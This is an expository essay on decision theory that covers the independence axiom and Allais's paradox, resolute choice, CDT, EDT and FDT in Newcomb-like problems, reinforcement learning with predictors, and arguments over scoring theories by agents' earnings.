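In *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay, Kendiukhov (2026) calls the independence axiom the parallel postulate of decision theory. Under this axiom, a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's other three axioms already give an agent a consistent ranking of all gambles, and independence also requires her to rank them by expected utility. Kendiukhov thinks decision theorists should stop trying to justify independence and study what happens without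 it, as Bolyai did with the parallel postulate.

The best-known case against the axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, sets out a version with these prizes:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
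| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 is certain, and gamble 4 to gamble 3 because gamble 4 has a much bigger prize and only a slightly lower chance of winning, 10% instead of 11%. But gambles 1 and 2 differ in exactly the same way as gambles 3 and 4. Only the 89% column changes between the pairs, and within each pair it is the same for both gambles.

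No utilities fit these preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility *v*. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 only if 1 > 0.10*v* + 0.89, which means *v* < 1.1. She prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 only if 0.10*v* > 0.11, which means *v* > 1.1.

Savage, whose own postulates rule out these preferences, found that he had them too. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes him comparing himself to a man who orders a $93.85 radio with a new car because the amount seems trifling next to the price of the car, and then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Savage decided that he had made an error. Kendiukhov disagrees, because in the first pair the 89% column is part of what makes gamble 1 certain, and a person who considers her whole situation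 may reasonably care about that.

### Hammond's result and resolute choice

The strongest arguments for independence concern choices made in stages. Suppose an agent with Allais's preferences will draw one of 100 tickets. If she draws one of the first 11, she can choose either $1 million or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The other tickets pay nothing. Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to gamble 3 and planning to take the risk amounts to gamble 4. She prefers gamble 4, so she plans to take the risk. But suppose that after drawing one of the first 11 tickets, she would prefer the certain million.

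A trader can exploit her. She begins with a contract for the million and pays $1 before the draw to swap it for the risky option. If she draws a lucky ticket, she pays another $1 to swap back. Whichever ticket she draws, she ends up poorer than if she had refused to trade.

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if she meets two conditions, which Kendiukhov describes as follows:

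- **Dynamic consistency.** She carries out the plans she makes.
- **Consequentialism.** At each point, her choice depends only on what is still possible.

Once she has drawn a lucky ticket, she can no longer get what the other 89 would have paid. By consequentialism, she must choose the same way whether they would have paid nothing or $1 million. By dynamic consistency, she must already have planned to choose that way in both cases. So if she prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, she must also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

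This argument requires both conditions, so an agent can keep Allais's preferences by giving up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 as *resolute choice*. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, picks the best and follows it. With a lucky ticket in her hand, she refuses the second trade and takes the risk, because that was the plan, so the trader cannot exploit her. Kendiukhov compares her to anyone who keeps a commitment after it has become a burden.

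She could instead predict that she will want to change back, and refuse the first trade. Kendiukhov originally thought this "sophisticated" strategy was also safe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something she could have kept for free, and Kendiukhov added a note accepting the correction.

### What a resolute agent gives up

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, divides the assumptions differently. His "consistency" requires an agent to choose at each point as she would if the rest of the decision were a new problem. A resolute agent violates this requirement. Hammond considers it almost a tautology, because the rest of the decision is all she still faces. If her earlier resolution matters to her, he would count keeping or breaking it among the consequences.

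Gustafsson gives an especially clear example of how Allais's preferences can cost an agent money. In a version of his argument with Allais's numbers, someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, the agent chooses between gamble 1 with a $1 fee and gamble 2 without one. After tails, she chooses between gamble 4 with a $1 fee and gamble 3 without one. If her preferences are strong enough to be worth a dollar, she pays the fee however the coin lands. Before the toss, her chances are therefore 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Choosing gambles 2 and 3 would have given her the same chances and saved her the dollar.

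A resolute agent notices this before the toss and plans differently. But every other plan includes taking gamble 2 after heads or gamble 3 after tails, so she might have to take a gamble she likes less than another still open to her, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. Thornley argues that she then either acts against her preferences or has changed them, and if she has changed them, resolute choice does not defend the preferences she started with. Kendiukhov replies that her preferences were always about the whole course of events and never changed. That reply is consistent, but such an agent cares about prizes she can no longer win or lose, and Hammond and Gustafsson would ask why she should.

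### Do these agents really violate independence?

Several commenters doubted that Kendiukhov's other examples violate independence. One example is an agent who maximizes the long-run growth of her wealth. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to her stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. She gains 5% of her stake on average, but if she bets everything each time, one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. She does better in the long run by staking a quarter of her wealth each time. Kendiukhov argues that she evaluates bets differently depending on how their results combine, which independence forbids. A commenter answered that she behaves just like someone who maximizes the expected *logarithm* of her final wealth, and such a person satisfies independence. Kendiukhov replied that the two behave differently when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, because his agent then ignores risk. The commenter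 said that they still behave almost identically if the bets are small, and that ignoring risk on large bets can ruin her.

Updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT, is another example. An updateless agent picks the best overall policy for the situations she might face, and keeps to it even after learning which situation she is in. Kendiukhov thinks she violates independence because she still gives weight to possibilities she has ruled out. A commenter objected that she obeys independence when she chooses among whole policies.

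The blackmailer who demands one dollar illustrates the objection. Suppose that ruin would cost the agent $1 million, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only one in ten million of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average. Refusing looks terrible once she has received a threat. But she chose that policy by an ordinary calculation of expected value, so she satisfies the axiom if her options are policies rather than single acts.

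The objection seems right about updateless agents, but it doesn't apply to Allais's preferences. Each of his gambles already covers everything that might happen, so an agent who prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3 violates independence even among whole policies.

Thornley has another way to reconcile those preferences with the axiom. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing than winning nothing when that was likely anyway, so the two zeros in the table may be different outcomes. Kendiukhov objects that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no choice could violate independence. Hammond accepts a similar point about his own version of consequentialism and thinks people should argue about which consequences matter. One commenter suggested a test in which the prizes go to a charity and the agent never learns the result, so she cannot be disappointed. Another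 said they would still choose as Allais predicted.

Kendiukhov's comparison with geometry is accurate in one respect, because independence, like the parallel postulate, does not follow from the other axioms, of which there are three, and some coherent preferences violate it. The trader tests independence only in combination with an assumption about how the agent acts over time, much as a light ray tests a geometry only in combination with physics. Someone who wants to keep Allais's preferences can change that assumption, just as Poincaré could keep Euclidean geometry by supposing that light bends. Physicists agreed on the observations, and mostly on which overall theory explained them best, but decision theorists do not agree on whether acting against a present preference is worse than giving up Allais's preferences.

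Kendiukhov also points out that the dispute over independence is separate from the one between CDT, EDT and FDT. Independence concerns how to rank gambles, whereas the three theories disagree about which gamble each act amounts to. Dropping the axiom would not settle Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever her attitude to risk, because she expects to get $1,000 more by doing so, whatever the opaque box contains. An EDT agent normally takes one, but if she cared only about avoiding the worst result, she would take both, since the opaque box alone might leave her with nothing.

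## Matching a decision theory to the environment

Once mathematicians accepted several geometries, physicists could ask which one fits the space we live in. Decision theorists might similarly ask which theory fits an agent's environment, instead of which theory is correct everywhere. CDT might be right for an agent whom nobody predicts, and FDT for one who lives among predictors. If so, people could settle the dispute case by case by finding out what kind of environment each agent is in.

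### Savage's small worlds

Savage restricted his own theory in this way, to "small worlds", which are decision problems simple enough to survey completely. He called its guiding principle "look before you leap", because the agent has to consider in advance everything she might learn and what she would do about it. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply it to a whole life, or even to a picnic, because nobody can foresee that much.

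The economist Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* why the restriction matters. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with each other. The agent starts from gut feelings about what is likely, asks what she would believe after each piece of evidence she might receive, and adjusts her answers until they fit together. Her final probabilities summarize those answers, so they are a poor guide if something happens that she never considered, as happened to many bankers in 2007 and 2008. She may then need to start again.

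Binmore complains that economists now apply the theory everywhere, and warns that later generations may group them with the flat-earthers, who never suspected that another geometry was possible. A surveyor can safely use Euclid's geometry in a field. But on the globe, a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270° instead of 180°. Binmore concludes that axioms have to suit the environment in which people use them, and wants a classification of large worlds so that theorists can design a decision theory for each kind. Physicists already use both relativity and quantum theory, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

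Newcomb's problem is a small world in Savage's sense, because it has two acts, two possible forecasts and a known accuracy, so the agent can consider every possibility before she chooses. But Binmore also advises anyone who extends axioms to new cases to review what their author took for granted. Savage's assumption that no act changes the probability of a state is harmless at a roulette table, but one-boxers and two-boxers apply it differently in Newcomb's problem. A classification that helps with their dispute would therefore have to sort environments by what is connected to the agent's choice and how it is connected.

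### Predictors and copies

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the theories in three environments. The first is the usual Newcomb's problem. In the second, *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone on seeing it full. In the third, she plays a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code. The table adds a case without prediction, in which a coin toss decided whether to fill the opaque box. The amounts in the table are average earnings, with predictors that are right 99% of the time.

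| Environment | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Takes both boxes: $501,000 | Takes both boxes: $501,000 | Takes both boxes: $501,000 |
| Prediction of her act | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 |
| Prediction whose result she sees before choosing | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes one box if it is full: $990,010 |
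| A copy of the agent | Defects, as does the copy | Cooperates, as does the copy | Cooperates, as does the copy |

EDT does worse in transparent Newcomb because an agent who can see the million learns nothing about it from her own choice. She takes both boxes, and the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. An FDT agent chooses a rule for responding to what she sees, and evaluates the rule as if she had not looked yet. Her rule is to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full and take it when the box is empty. The predictor fills the box 99% of the time, so she averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

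The predictor in this version has to forecast what she would do on seeing a full box. If it forecast her actual act instead, she could take one box when the million was missing and both when it was there, and every forecast would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat an accurate forecast as depending on the agent's rule, not on the act itself.

They also separate two features of FDT. It evaluates rules without considering what the agent has seen, and it treats her copies as changing when she does. A version of CDT with only the first feature takes one box in both kinds of Newcomb's problem, but it still defects against a copy, because changing one agent's rule has no physical effect on the other. So environments with predictors and those with copies give reasons for different changes to CDT.

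FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every row of the table, but the best choice of theory may still depend on the environment, because the theories differ in what an agent has to know to use them. An EDT agent can get her probabilities by watching similar agents choose. A CDT agent needs to know the effects of an act, which may take an experiment in which someone assigns acts at random. An FDT agent needs to know what would be different if every instance of her decision procedure gave another answer, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to find this out, even in principle.

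A simpler theory may therefore be the sensible choice in a simple environment. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid. Its acts are correlated only with their effects, such as moving right or removing dirt, so EDT works well and the robot needs no model of causes. Topper still considers FDT the better general theory.

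### A building with mixed rooms

Real agents often don't know which kind of environment they are in. Imagine a building where every room has Newcomb's two boxes. A share *p* of the rooms has a predictor with accuracy *a*. In the others, someone filled the opaque boxes without regard to who would come in, and a share *q* of those boxes holds the million. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart, so she needs one policy for all of them. Her average earnings are:

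- One box: *p* × *a* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with *q* are the same and cancel out. Taking one box earns more when *p*(2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means

*p*(2*a* − 1) > 0.001.

If the predictors are 99% accurate, one-boxers earn more on average when *p* is above about 0.00102, or roughly one room in 980. If one room in 100 has such a predictor, they earn $8,800 more on average. With predictors that are 55% accurate, the threshold is one room in 100. If every room has a predictor, as in the original problem, an accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

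An EDT agent who knows only these figures follows the threshold, and so does an FDT agent if the forecasts depend on her decision procedure. A CDT agent takes both boxes for every value of *p*. When predictors are rare enough for two-boxing to earn more, EDT and FDT also recommend it, so CDT does not earn more than they do at any value of *p*. This is a problem for the idea that each theory does better than the others in some environment. Euclid's geometry, by contrast, is right about a flat surface, where spherical geometry is wrong.

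CDT can earn more than EDT if the predictors work differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* examines how much changing the agents' theory from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. CDT earns more if this increase is smaller than the small sum divided by the large one, which is 0.001 here. In the building, the increase is *p*(2*a* − 1), so the condition is the same as before.

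But even when forecasts are very accurate, adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing may barely raise the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Suppose a predictor uses only people's age, sex and education, which correlate closely with their choices. If everyone then learned to use EDT and took one box, the forecasts would stay the same and each person would get $1,000 less than by taking both. An EDT agent who trusts the predictor's past record will still take one box, unless she notices that her choice gives no further evidence about the forecast once she accounts for her age, sex and education. An FDT agent who understands the method should take both, because the forecast doesn't depend on her decision procedure. If the predictor instead uses eye movements or brain activity that change with an agent's decision theory, the forecasts will change too, and one-boxing can earn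 more.

Matching a decision theory to an environment requires knowing how the predictors work as well as how often they are right. The best choice can differ between two equally accurate predictors, much as smoking can be evidence of cancer whether or not it causes the disease.

### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

An agent that doesn't know its environment can try to learn the best *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, by trial and error. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a common type of learning program often cannot do this in environments where rewards can depend on the program's policy as well as on the action it takes. These programs estimate how much reward each action brings, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others.

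Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 units of reward in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability with which the program takes one box. Suppose that the program starts by almost always taking one box:

1. It usually gets 10. When it experiments with taking both boxes, it usually gets 15.
2. Its estimate for two boxes rises above its estimate for one, so it switches.
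3. The opaque box is now almost always empty, and the program usually gets 5.
4. When it experiments with one box, it usually gets nothing, so it doesn't switch back.

Under any policy, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. But the average reward is 5 + 5*x*, where *x* is the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to always take one box. The program correctly learns which action gives more reward under its current policy, and this moves it away from the best policy.

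A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might select has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues proved a general theorem that if such a program keeps experimenting and its estimates become accurate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. Philosophers had already debated whether rational choices have to be ratifiable, and many explain ratifiability in causal terms.

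The result would be different if the predictor forecast each action, including the experiments, with a fixed accuracy. The box would then usually be full when the program took only that box, so the program could learn to one-box in the ordinary way. The same learning method can therefore lead to one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the predictor can foresee the program's random experiments.

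Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability ½. A program that takes the action it currently ranks highest, except in rare experiments, never chooses the cities with equal probability, so it cannot settle. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards depend continuously on the policy. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which even programs that can mix their actions evenly almost surely fail to settle on the ratifiable policy.

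They think such environments are common in practice. For example, in a trial where a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, careful driving may look excellent, because other drivers don't know which days those are. But once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, other drivers may start cutting in front of them.

One remedy is to have a program estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind generally converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected value among those they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies directly. It faced boxes with $1 and $10, and took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and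 both when it was below. The mixed building has the same threshold when every room has a predictor and the ratio between the sums is 0.1. But the researchers told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn what kind of environment it was in.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers environments that can use a copy of the agent to find out what the agent would do in other situations. One such environment tests how the agent would act if all its past rewards had been zero. The paper concludes that one-boxing is clearly optimal when Newcomb's problem is stated in these terms. Two-boxers can accept that one-boxing is the best policy and still ask why an agent should choose her act by working out which policy is best.

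The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to get a high score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected value. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that value, and the agent needs one to decide how to get the best score. Oesterheld showed that the situation determines which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour. A trained agent's behaviour in an environment is therefore not enough to show which theory is right for that environment, because it may come from the learning method or the overseer.

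### In a room with a predictor

Matching works well for some disagreements about how to choose. Aryal and colleagues also tested a cautious agent, which prepares for the worst case, against agents that rely on a prior probability. Each agent repeatedly chose between two levers. In safe worlds, one lever paid more often than the other. In risky worlds, the lever that paid more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000.

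When 99% of the worlds were risky, an agent that started out 99% sure of being in a safe world had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. An agent with an accurate prior did as well as the cautious one. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the cautious agent fell short of the best possible policy by a median of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an agent with an accurate prior. Caution is therefore worthwhile in some worlds and not in others, and people who know which kind of world they are in have little left to argue about.

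Newcomb's problem is different because an agent who follows CDT would still take both boxes if she knew more about her environment. Suppose someone tells her that the predictor in her room is 99% accurate and explains exactly how it works. She still finds that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in that room than taking one. She may also agree with every figure in the calculation about the building, including the higher average earnings of one-boxers.

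*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 essay, argues that two theories can share a complete causal and statistical model and still disagree about what to do, because they hold different things fixed. Environments still matter, according to the essay, because a theory that works in one class of problems may have serious drawbacks in another. But the essay also argues that whether a theory is acceptable depends on what we demand of the agent.

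One-boxers and two-boxers agree on what they will find in the boxes, so they can't test their theories against each other by opening them. People who disagree about the shape of a surface can measure a large triangle, and physicists can likewise test two accounts of space. Even Poincaré, who thought that one could always keep Euclid's geometry by changing the physics, expected both sides to agree on the readings. The obvious substitute for such a measurement is average earnings, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether earnings are a neutral measure.

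Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds when they analyse a decision. To calculate an expected utility is to argue that the decision resembles a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be a good one. A two-boxer can compare Newcomb's problem to a game in which someone has already drawn the ticket and the player may take an extra $1,000. A one-boxer can compare it to a choice between two lotteries, one with a 99% chance of the million and the other with a 1% chance. Both comparisons fit the facts about the room, so learning more about the room won't show which is better.

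One could instead accept both theories for the same environment. Bales argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* that the idea of a rationally permissible choice is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT are two ways to make it precise. Unlike the pluralism suggested by geometry, this kind doesn't assign the theories to different environments.

Matching works better when someone chooses a theory for *other* agents. Even a designer who follows CDT will build one-boxers to send into the mixed building when *p*(2*a* − 1) is above 0.001, provided no predictor has examined the agents yet, because what she builds affects what the predictors put in the boxes. A designer who follows EDT will do the same. The two designers can settle any disagreement about the right design by counting the rooms with predictors and checking the predictors' accuracy.

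Their agreement depends on timing. Suppose the predictors study the designer, forecast what kind of agent she will build, and fill the boxes before she builds it. She then faces Newcomb's problem herself. If she follows CDT, she will reason that her design can no longer affect what is in the boxes and build an agent that takes both.

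## Scoring decision theories by their outcomes

Outcome-based scoring judges decision theories by how well the agents that follow them fare. Agents who follow different theories can end up with different amounts of money, which anyone can count. Set theorists have no such test for the continuum hypothesis, because accepting it doesn't earn anyone money. If outcome-based scoring works, decision theorists could use it to settle disputes that argument has not settled. One-boxers and two-boxers already agree on the amounts, but they disagree about how much of the money to credit to an agent's decision.

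### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up far richer on average than two-boxers, and they take this as a sign that they choose better. The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported their taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose.

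This answer is more persuasive in James Joyce's version of the story, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. On Monday a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday the psychologist predicted whether you would accept, and paid $1,000,000 into your account if the prediction was that you would refuse. The million is already in the account or it isn't, so turning down the $1,000 now doesn't look like a way to get it. Joyce holds that CDT makes the best of whichever situation the agent is in.

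Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports the same answer with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box of anyone who has blue eyes and nothing in anyone else's. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes only the opaque box and nearly always gets the million, while a green-eyed agent takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is far richer because of her eye colour, even though her choice loses her $1,000 a month. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, that property explains why they are richer, as eye colour does in Bluecomb.

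A one-boxer can reply that the two cases differ in what the choice reveals. In Bluecomb, someone who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is good evidence about it. The comparison will convince only people who already think that such evidence shouldn't affect what she does.

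Lewis saw that his answer had this limit. He had hoped to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor can make irrational choices pay, whatever rationality turns out to be. So he imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. No such predictor is possible:

- If taking one box is irrational by that standard, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent news, so EDT recommends it.
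- If taking both boxes is irrational, the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so taking one is irrational after all.

An EDT agent can therefore never expect the irrational choice to pay more, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis called the result a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently say that they do. *Richness and rationality* defends the view that the argument leaves the dispute over CDT open, and names the philosopher Terry Horgan as another who thinks so.

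### Cases built to embarrass one side

Wells thinks that comparing riches is fair when everyone has the same opportunities, and describes a case where they do. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent must take the box, and any bill inside, but she may choose between taking it free and paying $3,000 for it. Nobody would normally pay. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and sets a light:

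- If the cheque is in the box and the forecast is that she won't pay, the light is on.
- If the bill is in the box and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. Suppose that the predictor is never wrong. An EDT agent who has looked at the light calculates these values:

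| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have foreseen this, and the light can then be on only if the cheque is in the box, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box without paying, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill. Paying also looks better when the light is off, so an EDT agent who looks will pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off.

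She knows this in advance. Before she looks, paying for the box is worth −$2,000 on average and taking it free is worth $1,000, so she would rather pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box free. On average, she loses $1,000 this way, while a CDT agent pays for nothing and gains $1,000. The coin toss determined what was in the box before the predictor acted, so the EDT agent can't blame her losses on worse opportunities. She could say that she loses only because she can't commit herself to taking the box free after she looks. Wells replies that CDT agents can't commit themselves either, and still do better.

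This is a strong case for CDT over EDT, but it gives no reason to prefer CDT to FDT. An FDT agent evaluates rules for responding to the light as if she had not seen it yet. No rule does better than always taking the box for free, so she too gains $1,000 on average.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which CDT loses money instead. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 25 cents on average if he buys, and an EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that at least one box must hold $3, so at least one has a probability of ½ or more of holding it. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it.

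The seller can also make the CDT agent lose money for certain. The day before the sale, she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

A buyer who tossed a coin to choose a box might avoid the loss, because the seller couldn't predict the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could threaten to empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin, and a CDT agent will then choose without tossing one. They also doubt that people are as unpredictable as this defence requires. One program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

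A defender of CDT can give Lewis's answer here too. People who decline probably had $3 in each box and left it there, whereas only one of the CDT agent's boxes contained money. But it is harder to excuse a theory whose followers pay when they could have declined.

If two-boxers reject riches as a measure of rationality, they need to say what should replace it. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* works towards an answer through a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. After several failed attempts, Chloe decides to score a choice by the wealth it creates rather than the wealth the agent ends up with. She compares what the agent got with what the other option would have paid with the same contents in the boxes. By this measure, taking both boxes creates $1,000 and taking one destroys $1,000, whatever the predictor did. Chloe likens the million to an inheritance, because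 receiving one doesn't make the heir a good investor.

They test the proposal on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe takes X and gets $10 on average, when Y would have paid $20, so she destroys $10. Erica takes Y and gets $20, but X would have paid her $90 on average, so she destroys $70. Chloe concludes that she chose better, although she made half as much. Her measure is as exact as Erica's, but only someone who already leaned towards CDT would have picked it.

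### Varying acts or whole theories

Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. On this view, a decision theorist should work like a researcher testing drugs, changing one thing, controlling for the rest, and looking for principles only after seeing the results. The experiments are imaginary, because the description of a problem is enough to work out what would happen.

Greene traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people who can't communicate win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. According to Greene, game theory's standard advice is to choose at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought the rule that works best here is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

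In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter changes and what she holds fixed:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Better in Newcomb's problem | Better when the agent sees into both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act | Everything the act is no evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
| The whole decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

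The top row gives CDT's recommendations and the middle row gives EDT's. The experiment in the bottom row begins before the prediction, when an agent can still adopt a theory. Her theory affects what the predictor puts in the box, so agents whose theory recommends taking one box get richer. Greene calls theories that aim at this kind of success "success-first" decision theories.

In the version where the agent can see the money, EDT agents take both boxes and end up as poor as CDT agents, while FDT agents usually get the million. Greene concludes that the riches of EDT agents in the ordinary problem don't vindicate their theory, because the success doesn't generalize. Defenders of EDT can answer, as Erica does, that someone looking at a million and someone looking at an empty box face different choices, so comparing their earnings is unfair. But this answer excuses the poverty of EDT agents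 in much the same way as Lewis excused his own.

Greene can use this approach to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem without appealing to intuition or axioms. Neither an agent's act nor her decision theory causes the lesion, so refraining would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

Greene prefers to vary whole theories when asking what is rational. Ignorance, bad luck and limited ability can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. So once the experimenter has removed differences in knowledge, luck and ability, the agents who do best should be the most rational. Two-boxers can still ask why this should matter to someone whose boxes are already full or empty. Greene's table clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't settle which experiment to run, and they will disagree about that for the same reasons.

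Greene's experiment also doesn't always favour taking one box. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have caused it. One-boxers will still be richer on average, but on Greene's view the comparison then tests whatever produced the agents, not their rationality. FDT still recommends one box if the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure.

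Existing success-first theories have trouble with timing too. A resolute agent, who sticks to her earlier plans, takes one box only if she learned of the forecast in time to make a plan. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed that agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, such an agent has to estimate how likely it is that the forecast has already happened, without even knowing the date. Greene thinks FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't rely on causation or time.

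### A problem for every theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) argues that there is no decision theory of the kind success-first theorists might hope to find, one whose followers always do at least as well as everyone else. In its counterexample to any given theory X, an agent may take one of two boxes, but not both. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

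| What X permits | Opaque box | An agent who follows X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 from the clear box |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 from the clear box |

If X permits only one of the boxes, a theory that recommends the other earns exactly $1,000 more. If X permits both, a theory that recommends the clear box earns at least as much. Adding a special instruction to X for this problem doesn't help, because Skalse can build a new problem from the amended theory. Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number works in a similar way.

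Skalse's problem is fair by Greene's standard, which excludes problems in which the rewards depend on which theory the agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as a drug trial proves nothing if someone poisons all the patients who get the drug. In Skalse's problem, the boxes hold the same amounts whoever is choosing, and the person who fills them needs to know only what X permits, not which theory the agent follows. Followers of X therefore can't use Lewis's answer that their rivals had better options.

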